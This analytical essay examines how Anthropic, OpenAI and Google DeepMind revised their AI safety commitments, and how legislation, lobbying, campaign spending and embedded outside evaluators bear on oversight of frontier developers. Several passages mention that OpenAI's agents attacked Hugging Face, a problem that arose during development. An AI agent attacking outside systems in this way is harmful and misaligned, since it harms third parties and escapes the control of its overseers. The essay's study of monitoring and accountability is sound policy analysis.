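On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy, ending its promise to stop whenever its safeguards fell short. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Part of the undertaking remains. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, the company promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

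Anthropic must delay if it has, or is about to have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. It must also delay if it has not yet matched the precautions of competitors with such a model and has strong evidence that all of them can make that argument.

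Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. If even one competitor has poor safeguards, or safeguards that Anthropic cannot assess, Anthropic no longer has to match the others. This is also the most likely kind of race, given how close together the leading American developers usually are.

Before February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop in certain conditions, but for most of those conditions it has since only reserved the right to stop. In April it added a sentence to make clear that it can still choose to pause, and it now writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even when no rule requires it. When Anthropic delayed its next training run in November, Amodei presented the measures he announced as voluntary.

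Anthropic's chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the dangers that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust that chooses most of its members must also approve. The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice.

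Anthropic accepted new disclosure duties in return for the freedom it took back. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers would need to judge the danger. The company also commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed its procedures, and lets employees report breaches anonymously.

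Anthropic also publishes safety goals with target dates, though it calls them "not hard commitments". One goal was to build a system that finds ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. These measures make it easier to see what Anthropic is doing, but together they burden the company much less than a halt in training would.

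### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the most careless would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

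Anthropic gave three more reasons. Unclear test results made it hard to persuade other companies and governments that a threshold mattered. American politics had turned against regulation. And one company might not be able to build some of the safeguards for the highest levels by itself. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but thought this would betray the spirit of the policy.

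### Exceptions for careless rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in several kinds of danger. OpenAI would stop developing any model that was still Critical with safeguards in place. In April 2025 it dropped the Low and Medium ratings. The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* called this a loss, because the full scale had helped people see how close a model was to the point where training should stop.

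Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time that the company had not yet decided what those safeguards would be. OpenAI promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had decided. An internal group of senior staff makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders.

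OpenAI also added a clause about rivals, which it explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the danger in the world has actually changed, and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase that danger. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

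Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, and OpenAI normally requires an 8. If a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards of 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. Other developers with the same clause could also drop to 4. Only the requirement that the change not add to the overall risk could keep OpenAI near 8, but OpenAI makes that judgement itself, and outsiders would find it hard to check. The duty to announce the change is more useful to outsiders, because a company that relaxed its safeguards in secret would clearly have broken the rule.

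Google DeepMind wrote in its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, that it would pause development or release, or take other protective steps, if a model neared a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic took much the same position a year later, and this drew more publicity because Anthropic had originally promised more.

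| Rule | When the company would stop or wait | Who decides | Effect of a rival's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | a careful rival is close to building AGI first | OpenAI | a careful rival's lead is the reason to stop |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | its safety measures fall behind its models | Anthropic | none, except in an extreme emergency |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | a model is Critical and OpenAI has not specified the safeguards | OpenAI's leaders, with internal advice | a careless rival may justify weaker safeguards |
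| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | internal bodies have not accepted the case for releasing a dangerous model | Google's internal bodies | adoption may depend on similar rules elsewhere |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or its close rivals are all safer | chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | one careless rival close behind removes the duty to delay |

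In 2018 OpenAI saw a rival's progress as a possible reason to stop, but since 2024 the companies have mostly treated it as a reason to keep going.

The people who run the tests matter as much as the executives who read the results. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

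### The case against the rewrites

Critics object most to the timing. Two weeks before withdrawing its promise to stop, Anthropic announced on 10 February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

OpenAI's timing was similar. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, less than two weeks after warning that Astra might be Critical, and with part of its training on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports the company's explanation that its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that had been mostly hypothetical in 2023. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated the model Critical, the first it had put at that level.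 Thresholds are meant to apply when a model reaches them, so critics can fairly ask what purpose they serve if the company rewrites its rules at that point.

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the rewrite on the forum LessWrong, conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to stop, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly said so more than a dozen times and had invited outsiders to hold the company to it. If the commenter is right, Anthropic gained trust from a promise that the policy's text no longer fully supported after October 2024.

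An older complaint is that companies used these rules to argue against stopping at all. Soon after Anthropic published its policy, Leahy and Gabe, who wanted a halt to AGI development, wrote that Amodei had used it to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that helped develop the idea of such policies, called them a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Gabe accused safety researchers of lying, because some publicly endorsed a way to continue development while privately thinking it should stop.

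One reader answered that people can honestly campaign for a second-best policy. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour may ask for $15 because it is more likely to pass. This is a good defence against the charge of lying, but it does not address any effect the promises had on the debate. If legislators gave up on a moratorium partly because developers had promised to stop themselves, they lost the safeguard they were relying on when that promise was dropped. Nobody has shown how many legislators reasoned this way.

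Another reader predicted that Anthropic would be tempted to say its models had not reached level 3 after accepting Amazon's promise of $4 billion. Anthropic instead applied level 3 in May 2025, when it could have claimed that the evidence was unclear. But Anthropic says the safeguards for that level came at a reasonable cost, so its decision is weak evidence of what it would have done if complying had meant stopping.

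### The case for them

Defenders of the rewrite say that Anthropic knew too little in 2023 to write good rules for 2026. Language models then were essentially chat programs, whereas current ones can use computers and carry out long tasks on their own. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund prefer honesty about what a company can do to a promise it will not keep. They also worry that other developers will use Anthropic's candour as an excuse.

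Anthropic's ignorance in 2023 justifies some parts of the rewrite better than others. Anthropic learned that its tests gave unclear answers, which is a good reason to change the tests or to require more caution in doubtful cases, but not to drop the consequence of failing them. The problem of competition was not new. Anthropic says the policy's writers realised in 2023 that one company would probably be unable to build some of the later safeguards alone, and hoped that governments would have stepped in by then. So the main change was in Anthropic's expectation of government help, and the 2023 text had not made the promise conditional on that help.

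The claim that stopping alone achieves nothing also needs qualifying. Anthropic still promises to delay if it is far enough ahead, so it accepts that a lone delay is worthwhile in that case. The claim is stronger in a close race, but even there it is a weaker argument against a short pause than against an indefinite one. Anthropic could have promised to stop for, say, two months and then decide publicly whether to continue. Crossing the threshold would then still have had a consequence.

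### Telling revision from retreat

Companies should change rules that turn out to be wrong, so a revision alone is weak evidence of bad faith. Readers can better distinguish an honest correction from a retreat by checking when the company made the change, how much notice it gave, and whether it still carries a comparable burden afterwards.

When a company rewrites its rule shortly before a model reaches the threshold, the timing suggests a retreat, but it is easy to give this evidence too much weight. Suppose a company that wants to escape its rule has an 80 percent chance of rewriting it in the three months before a model reaches the threshold, and a company revising it honestly has a 10 percent chance. An observer who thought the two kinds of company equally likely should put the chance of a retreat at 89 percent after seeing a rewrite in that period. But honest companies also learn most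 about a threshold as their models approach it. If an honest company's chance of a rewrite in that period is really 50 percent, the observer should put the chance of a retreat at only 62 percent.

Whether a company gave notice of a change is easier to verify. Anthropic published its reasons at length, keeps the old versions of its policy online, and acted before it had declared a model over the threshold that worried it. This is much better than breaking the rule in silence. But it announced the new policy on the day it took effect, so outsiders had no chance to object while the old one was still in force. A company making an honest correction loses little by publishing a draft three months ahead.

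The burden is the most informative of the three because it is what a retreating company wants to avoid. A company that finds a test unreliable can replace it with one that is just as likely to make the company stop. Several of Anthropic's smaller changes added burdens. In 2025 it created a new threshold for state-run weapons programmes, and in April 2026 it let the trust demand outside reviews. But the burden of its duty to stop clearly fell.

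The definition of a highly capable model is a harder case. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that AI must double the pace of progress compared with the past, not just compared with what the pace would have been without AI. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace and AI brought it back to the old rate, the model would not count as highly capable, even though progress was twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Anthropic explained the change openly, saying that it wanted to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and that a steady trend might just continue. The narrower reading also postpones the promises to delay and the compulsory outside review. Two months later Amodei wrote that self-improvement had drastically sped up progress.

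OpenAI's rewritten rule could still prove stricter than the one it replaces. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company wrote that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work. The requirement would apply to every such run, not only to models over a threshold. OpenAI was still working on the framework that would codify it, and called full safety cases an aspiration. The rule's strictness will depend largely on whether developers have to stop a run when their documentation is unconvincing.

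### When a published rule has legal force

California, New York and the European Union have begun to give these frameworks legal consequences. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. These developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

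A developer that promised in this framework to stop at a threshold, and then secretly continued past it, would therefore be breaking the law. But SB 53 does not require developers to make such a promise, and it lets them choose their own thresholds. A developer can also legally delete its promise if it publishes an explanation.

Companies also choose which promises to put in the legally required document. Anthropic meets these requirements through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. A company that breaks a promise in its more ambitious document does not automatically breach the legally required one, although California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may still apply to what the company writes outside the required document.

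In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model OpenAI had rated High for hacking ability, without safeguards against misalignment that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement covered only models that could also work on their own for long periods. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already qualified the requirement with the word "probably". Under SB 53, unlike under a voluntary policy, such an ambiguity can decide whether a company owes a fine.

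New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators agreed to remove that ban, which would have been closer to a legal duty to stop than anything in SB 53.

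The EU's AI Act comes closest to such a duty. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to public safety or society. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to continue developing, selling or using a model unless they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. They write their own criteria, but they must give the Commission's AI Office the framework that contains them and any updates, so an official can ask why a criterion has become easier to meet. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more, and to restrict a model's sale in Europe.

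California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which a company with sales of $50 billion a year takes in about every ten minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days of sales. A developer that expected to lose a month's sales by stopping might still prefer to pay either fine, though it would also have to consider the risk of a ban in Europe and what an investigation might reveal.

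None of these laws would have prevented Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. Requiring companies to publish any weakening of a framework 90 days before it took effect would not have prevented the rewrite either, but Anthropic would have had to keep the old promise for three more months while people argued about the new one.

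## Lobbying and campaign money as evidence

AI companies helped shape California's and New York's AI laws by lobbying legislators while the bills were pending. Such lobbying is often better evidence of a company's motives than an executive's essay, because a company that supports a bill may soon have to obey it. Lobbying and campaign donations also cost money, and American law requires some disclosure of both. A letter about a bill addresses a specific text, so readers can see which clauses the company wanted to change.

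Opposition is easy to misread, however, because a company can want regulation and still oppose a bad bill. Suppose a company that wants restraint opposes 30 percent of safety bills because it finds them badly drafted, and a company that is only positioning itself opposes 80 percent. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely should lower the probability that a company is sincere from 50 percent to 27 percent after it opposes one bill, and to 5 percent after it opposes three. But the 5 percent figure assumes that the company had a separate reason each time. If it opposed all three because it wanted Congress to act instead of the states, the three together are little more evidence than one.

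A more useful test is how the company responds to a later bill that resolves its stated objection. A company that meant the objection should support that bill, while one that wanted no rules will probably raise a new objection.

### OpenAI in Washington and Brussels

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also recommended safety standards and independent audits. The European Union was then finishing its AI Act, and a month later TIME reported, citing documents obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken it. In a September 2022 paper, the company had written that GPT-3 by itself "is not a high-risk system" and argued that general-purpose models should not automatically fall into the Act's strictly regulated high-risk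 category.

OpenAI wrote the paper for officials and did not publish it, which makes it closer to one of Jervis's indices than Altman's testimony was. But the paper and the testimony contradict each other less than critics suggested. OpenAI sent the paper eight months before the hearing, before ChatGPT existed, and Altman wanted licences only for models above some threshold. His remarks in London about a week after the hearing are harder to reconcile with his testimony. He said that OpenAI would try to comply with the European law and would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

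Altman was thus enthusiastic about a hypothetical agency but wary of a law that was about to be enacted. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He may have changed his mind about licensing in those two years, but legislators would have been wrong to take his 2023 proposal as a lasting position.

### SB 1047 in California

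In 2024 the California legislature debated SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to write and follow safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and allowed the state to sue developers that didn't. According to a Reuters report in ThePrint, OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill created legal uncertainty. Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns.

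Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. The first change it requested in its letter was a shift "from prescriptive pre-harm enforcement to a deterrence model". Under that model, the state would mostly hold companies responsible for catastrophes they had caused, and would not tell them beforehand which precautions to take. A careless developer that had not yet caused a catastrophe would therefore have faced less risk of state enforcement.

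Legislators accepted much of this. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that they dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and narrowed the state's powers to act before any harm occurred. They let another agency set binding requirements for private auditors, which still worried Anthropic. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) concluded that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

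Critics can fairly say that Anthropic helped remove some of the bill's strongest parts and then gave the rest lukewarm support. Even so, the amended bill would have bound Anthropic and made its safety plans relevant in lawsuits, and it went further than OpenAI, Google or Meta would accept. Elon Musk also endorsed the bill, which would have covered xAI's largest models. His endorsement is better evidence of concern than his signature on the 2023 pause letter, because he had no model to pause when he signed the letter.

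Anthropic later changed its view of enforcement before harm. In June 2026 Dario Amodei asked for a government power to block releases, which went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic had argued in 2024 that detailed rules were too inflexible for such an early stage, so a stricter position two years later is consistent with its reasoning. A less flattering explanation is that Anthropic asked legislators to soften SB 1047 when the bill was close to becoming law, whereas Amodei proposed the power to block releases when it had little chance of passing soon.

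### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which relied on disclosure more than liability. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists Anthropic among the supporters. Two industry groups opposed the bill, and three more, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it. A reader who looks only at developers' own statements can miss this kind of opposition, because a company can say nothing about a bill while belonging to an association that fights it.

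*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. One late amendment let developers send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for internally used models instead of publishing the assessments. Companies use their newest models internally first, including to speed up their own research, so the amendment kept some of the information most relevant to a slowdown from the public.

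OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Lehane (2025), set out the company's position in a letter to Newsom on 11 August 2025. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, he asked California to treat developers as compliant with its rules if they signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's code of practice, or made a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency. He did not mention SB 53 by name. OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the European code, and it was already committed to working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so it would have met California's requirements without doing anything new.

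The European half of the request is defensible because the code is in some respects stricter than SB 53, and a company might reasonably want to avoid duplicate paperwork. The federal half is harder to defend because OpenAI's federal agreement, a voluntary arrangement for testing capabilities that matter to national security, would have replaced duties that California could enforce with fines.

A year later, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI fait volte-face sur la sécurité de l’IA en Californie* (Begeek, 2026) adds that OpenAI wanted more monitoring and better cybersecurity while models are still in development and testing. Such rules would affect OpenAI's own next model, which makes the request better evidence of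 concern than most endorsements. But OpenAI made the request a month after the attack, which could have led legislators to write something harsher.

New York Assembly member Alex Bores wrote the RAISE Act. Anthropic had no official position when the legislature passed it in June 2025, though Jack Clark worried publicly about large fines for small companies. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI lists both the RAISE Act and SB 53 among the laws it "has supported". For SB 53, that description is hard to reconcile with the August 2025 letter.

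### Should federal law override the states?

Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025, with 741 AI bills pending in the states, OpenAI asked the Trump administration for federal preemption, which would prevent states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. OpenAI suggested replacing state laws with a voluntary framework that would give companies a single "front door" to the federal government. It had opposed SB 1047 on the grounds that it wanted federal regulation, but its proposal contained no federal rules. One test of a company's sincerity is to wait for a bill that meets its objection and see whether the company supports it, and OpenAI's proposal counts against it on that test.

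The House of Representatives soon passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a tax bill. Amodei attacked the ban in the New York Times in June 2025, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" that would leave "no national policy as a backstop", according to Quartz. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The ban Amodei opposed would have saved Anthropic the cost of complying with state laws, though it would have saved Anthropic's rivals that cost too.

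Supporters of preemption then offered a concession. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would also require two audits a year of the largest developers. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about AI's dangers.

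OpenAI called this work "a productive step forward" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). In the same post, Lehane praised the laws of California, New York and Illinois and asked other states to copy their core elements. He called this strategy "reverse federalism" because matching state laws would add up to a national standard that Congress could adopt. He also warned that without discipline the states risked "policy creep".

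Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* describes the company's aim as state laws that "the industry can live with". If every state copies the same moderate law, none passes a stricter one, so OpenAI could get much of what it wanted from preemption by supporting regulation. The Illinois law is evidence against that reading because it requires independent audits, which California and New York did not. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a campaign group that sponsored SB 53 and has often criticised OpenAI, told Politico he was pleasantly surprised that the company had endorsed the Illinois law.

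### Federal bills in the autumn of 2026

On 9 September, three days before Amodei's first essay on pacing, OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. Lehane called for common tests, independent assessments, incident reports and monitoring for misaligned behaviour. He wrote that governments should also set shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

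*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists a compulsory alignment test before deployment among the requests. Lehane, however, wrote in his post that OpenAI had introduced the test for its own model Astra, and he did not ask Congress to require it of everyone. The difference in wording is small, but a company can later drop its own practice, which it could not do with a legal requirement.

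Lehane also endorsed four California bills and admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them. All four had already passed the legislature, and Stanciuc reports that Newsom had signed two of them the day before. Endorsing those two could hardly affect whether they became law, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would support when its support mattered.

The company took a more useful position on 15 September, when Lehane supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its requirement for independent audits. The bill, which Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin had introduced in July, would also require incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the size of the developer (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure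 that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI had never before backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. This partly meets the objection it had made to SB 1047 two years earlier.

Amodei published his own outline of a federal law on 30 November. It has five principles, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists them:

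- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing the frontier of AI

Amodei opposed broad preemption of state laws, writing that a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling". He wanted states to be free to go further "in most areas", which leaves room for some preemption. He also wrote that complying with a safety law should not protect a developer from being sued for harm it carelessly caused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed on both points.

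Amodei's position on liability is informative because legislators often offer companies protection from lawsuits in exchange for accepting regulation, and Anthropic would benefit from that protection. The first three principles would require little change from the company, since it already assesses and tests its models and has begun to admit evaluators. The last two would restrict its training. But Amodei described the plan as an "early outline", so Anthropic has not had to accept or oppose a particular limit in a bill. Its lobbyists' response to the first bill with such a limit will be better evidence than the essay.

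### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

AI companies and their executives also spent heavily on the midterm elections, mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and planned to spend $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support AI-friendly candidates of both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back. Its rival, Public First, favours tighter regulation.

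The table combines figures from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a tracker based on federal filings, with Axios' reporting on Public First in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

| Donor | Amount | Recipient | Kind of donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $50 million | Leading the Future | technology investors |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | $25 million | Leading the Future | executive |
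| Anthropic | at least $20 million | Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to the network's super PACs | company |
| Dario Amodei | $1 million | Public First | executive |
| Meta | $65 million | two committees of its own, both dormant | company |

NOTUS does not name OpenAI among the donors to Leading the Future, so headlines that treat the network's victories as OpenAI's are inaccurate. Brockman's personal gift of $25 million shows what he wants, but the company's other leaders may disagree. Public First says OpenAI employees have given it money too. Still, Brockman is OpenAI's president, and a gift that large is hard to dismiss as purely private.

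*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic gave as a company, on the condition that Public First Action not spend the money on elections. The condition has a limited effect, because a group that receives $20 million for public education can spend more of its other money on campaigns. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, and outsiders know about this gift because Anthropic announced it. Disclosure on the other side is also patchy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says broke federal rules.

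The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York. Leading the Future opposed him and Public First supported him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher. Brockman, OpenAI's president, had helped fund the campaign against Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, which OpenAI says it supported. This is among the clearest conflicts between words and money in the record, although the money came from Brockman rather than the company.

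By late June, pro-safety groups had spent nearly $28 million in the primaries, against $22 million by groups that wanted lighter rules (Fortune, 2026). Leading the Future won some early contests, and *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (Axios, 2026) reports that the group spent $500,000 on one winner in Texas and $750,000 on another. These victories may mean little, because the cryptocurrency network on which the AI groups modelled themselves won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

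Both AI networks then became cautious. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and Leading the Future still had $34 million in hand. Campaign observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. AI super PACs lost their largest general-election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed elsewhere also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the Democrats' victory to voters' anger about data centres.

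The election results affect how to interpret the donors' next moves, though they are not evidence of the donors' sincerity. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and a developer that endorses regulation then will be siding with the party in power. An endorsement from 2024 or 2025, when Washington was hostile to new rules, is better evidence that a company wanted them.

### When support is also positioning

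Stanciuc makes the main objection to treating support for regulation as a sign of sincerity, which is that companies that ask for rules usually want a particular kind. A large developer can afford audits and compliance staff, so it may support rules to raise its rivals' costs. To test for this, it helps to ask whether the bill would restrict the supporter's own next model and whether the company asked for exemptions it would use itself.

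OpenAI's August 2025 letter does badly on both, since OpenAI already qualified for the exemption it requested. Its September 2026 proposal does better. Lehane wanted the federal rules to cover a handful of well-resourced laboratories and exempt start-ups and most open models. These exemptions would help OpenAI's smaller competitors, which a company trying to shut them out would not want. But the proposal included no limit on speed, only a request that governments work one out.

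Anthropic's support for SB 53 passes the second test more clearly than the first. The law covers Anthropic but mostly requires it to publish the kinds of documents it already published. Amodei's speed limits would pass both tests if they became law. His essay also asks Congress for three bills to restrain China, including stricter controls on chips. These may be good policy, but supporting them doesn't show that Anthropic is willing to slow down, because they would burden Chinese developers and American chipmakers and place almost no burden on Anthropic.

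A company can fail these tests for honest reasons, for example if a bill duplicates rules it already follows. It can also pass them while expecting the bill to be defeated. The most convincing evidence would be a developer lobbying for a limit on its own training when the bill was a few votes short of passing, but no frontier developer has yet been in that position.

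## Outside evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. By early December, the two companies had announced agreements that outsiders could compare with these promises.

Embedded evaluators can also make a company's other promises more credible, because breaches are more likely to be discovered. In the earlier example, keeping a promise to delay cost a company 10, and being caught breaking it cost 12. A company that cares only about profit will keep that promise if outsiders catch more than five in six breaches. Leaks alone are unlikely to reveal that many, but an evaluator inside the company might.

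### Why a company's own reports are not enough

Frontier developers already publish long reports on the risks of their models. But Amodei concedes that Anthropic chooses what its reports include, and a company can use that choice to look careful without writing anything false.

Suppose a careful company passes 90 percent of safety checks and a careless one passes 50 percent. Each runs ten checks and publishes three that it passed. The careless company will have at least three passes about 95 percent of the time, so its report will nearly always look as good as the careful company's. An observer who thought a company equally likely to be either kind should raise the chance that it is careful from 50 to only 51 percent after seeing such a report. If an outsider had picked three checks at random and the company had passed them all, the chance would be 85 percent.

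Publishing everything would solve this problem, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and that details of the company's computing and training are commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

Testing finished models from outside misses a lot. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company is using a model internally, long before the public can use it. Others depend on the company's procedures, for example whether it monitors every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning.

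### The supervisors inside banks

Amodei cites banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators. American regulators keep examiners at the largest banks year-round. The examiners read internal records, question staff and report to the regulator. The bank has to let them in, and the regulator can order it to change its practices.

Karpf's objection to the comparison applies here, since an evaluator at an AI company has no such power behind it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave to METR, the nonprofit evaluator that Amodei suggested for the job, whereas nobody can opt out of oversight that the law requires. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks outside testers can find faults but cannot change a company's behaviour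 without other tools, including a duty on the company to fix what they find.

Bank examiners mostly keep their findings confidential, while METR will publish its own. Customers, legislators and rivals can then react, and those reactions are the main penalty an evaluator can bring about. Examiners' legal power does not guarantee success. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that Fed supervisors had noticed weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

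### What the companies promised

Anthropic promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models.

Neither Amodei nor Sam Altman, who made the promise for OpenAI, defined "employee-like", even though a new engineer sees very different things from a head of research. Anyone judging the promise needs a clearer standard, and GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* offered one nine days later. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear route for raising serious concerns. The assessments should cover at least how the company monitors its internal AI agents, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment.

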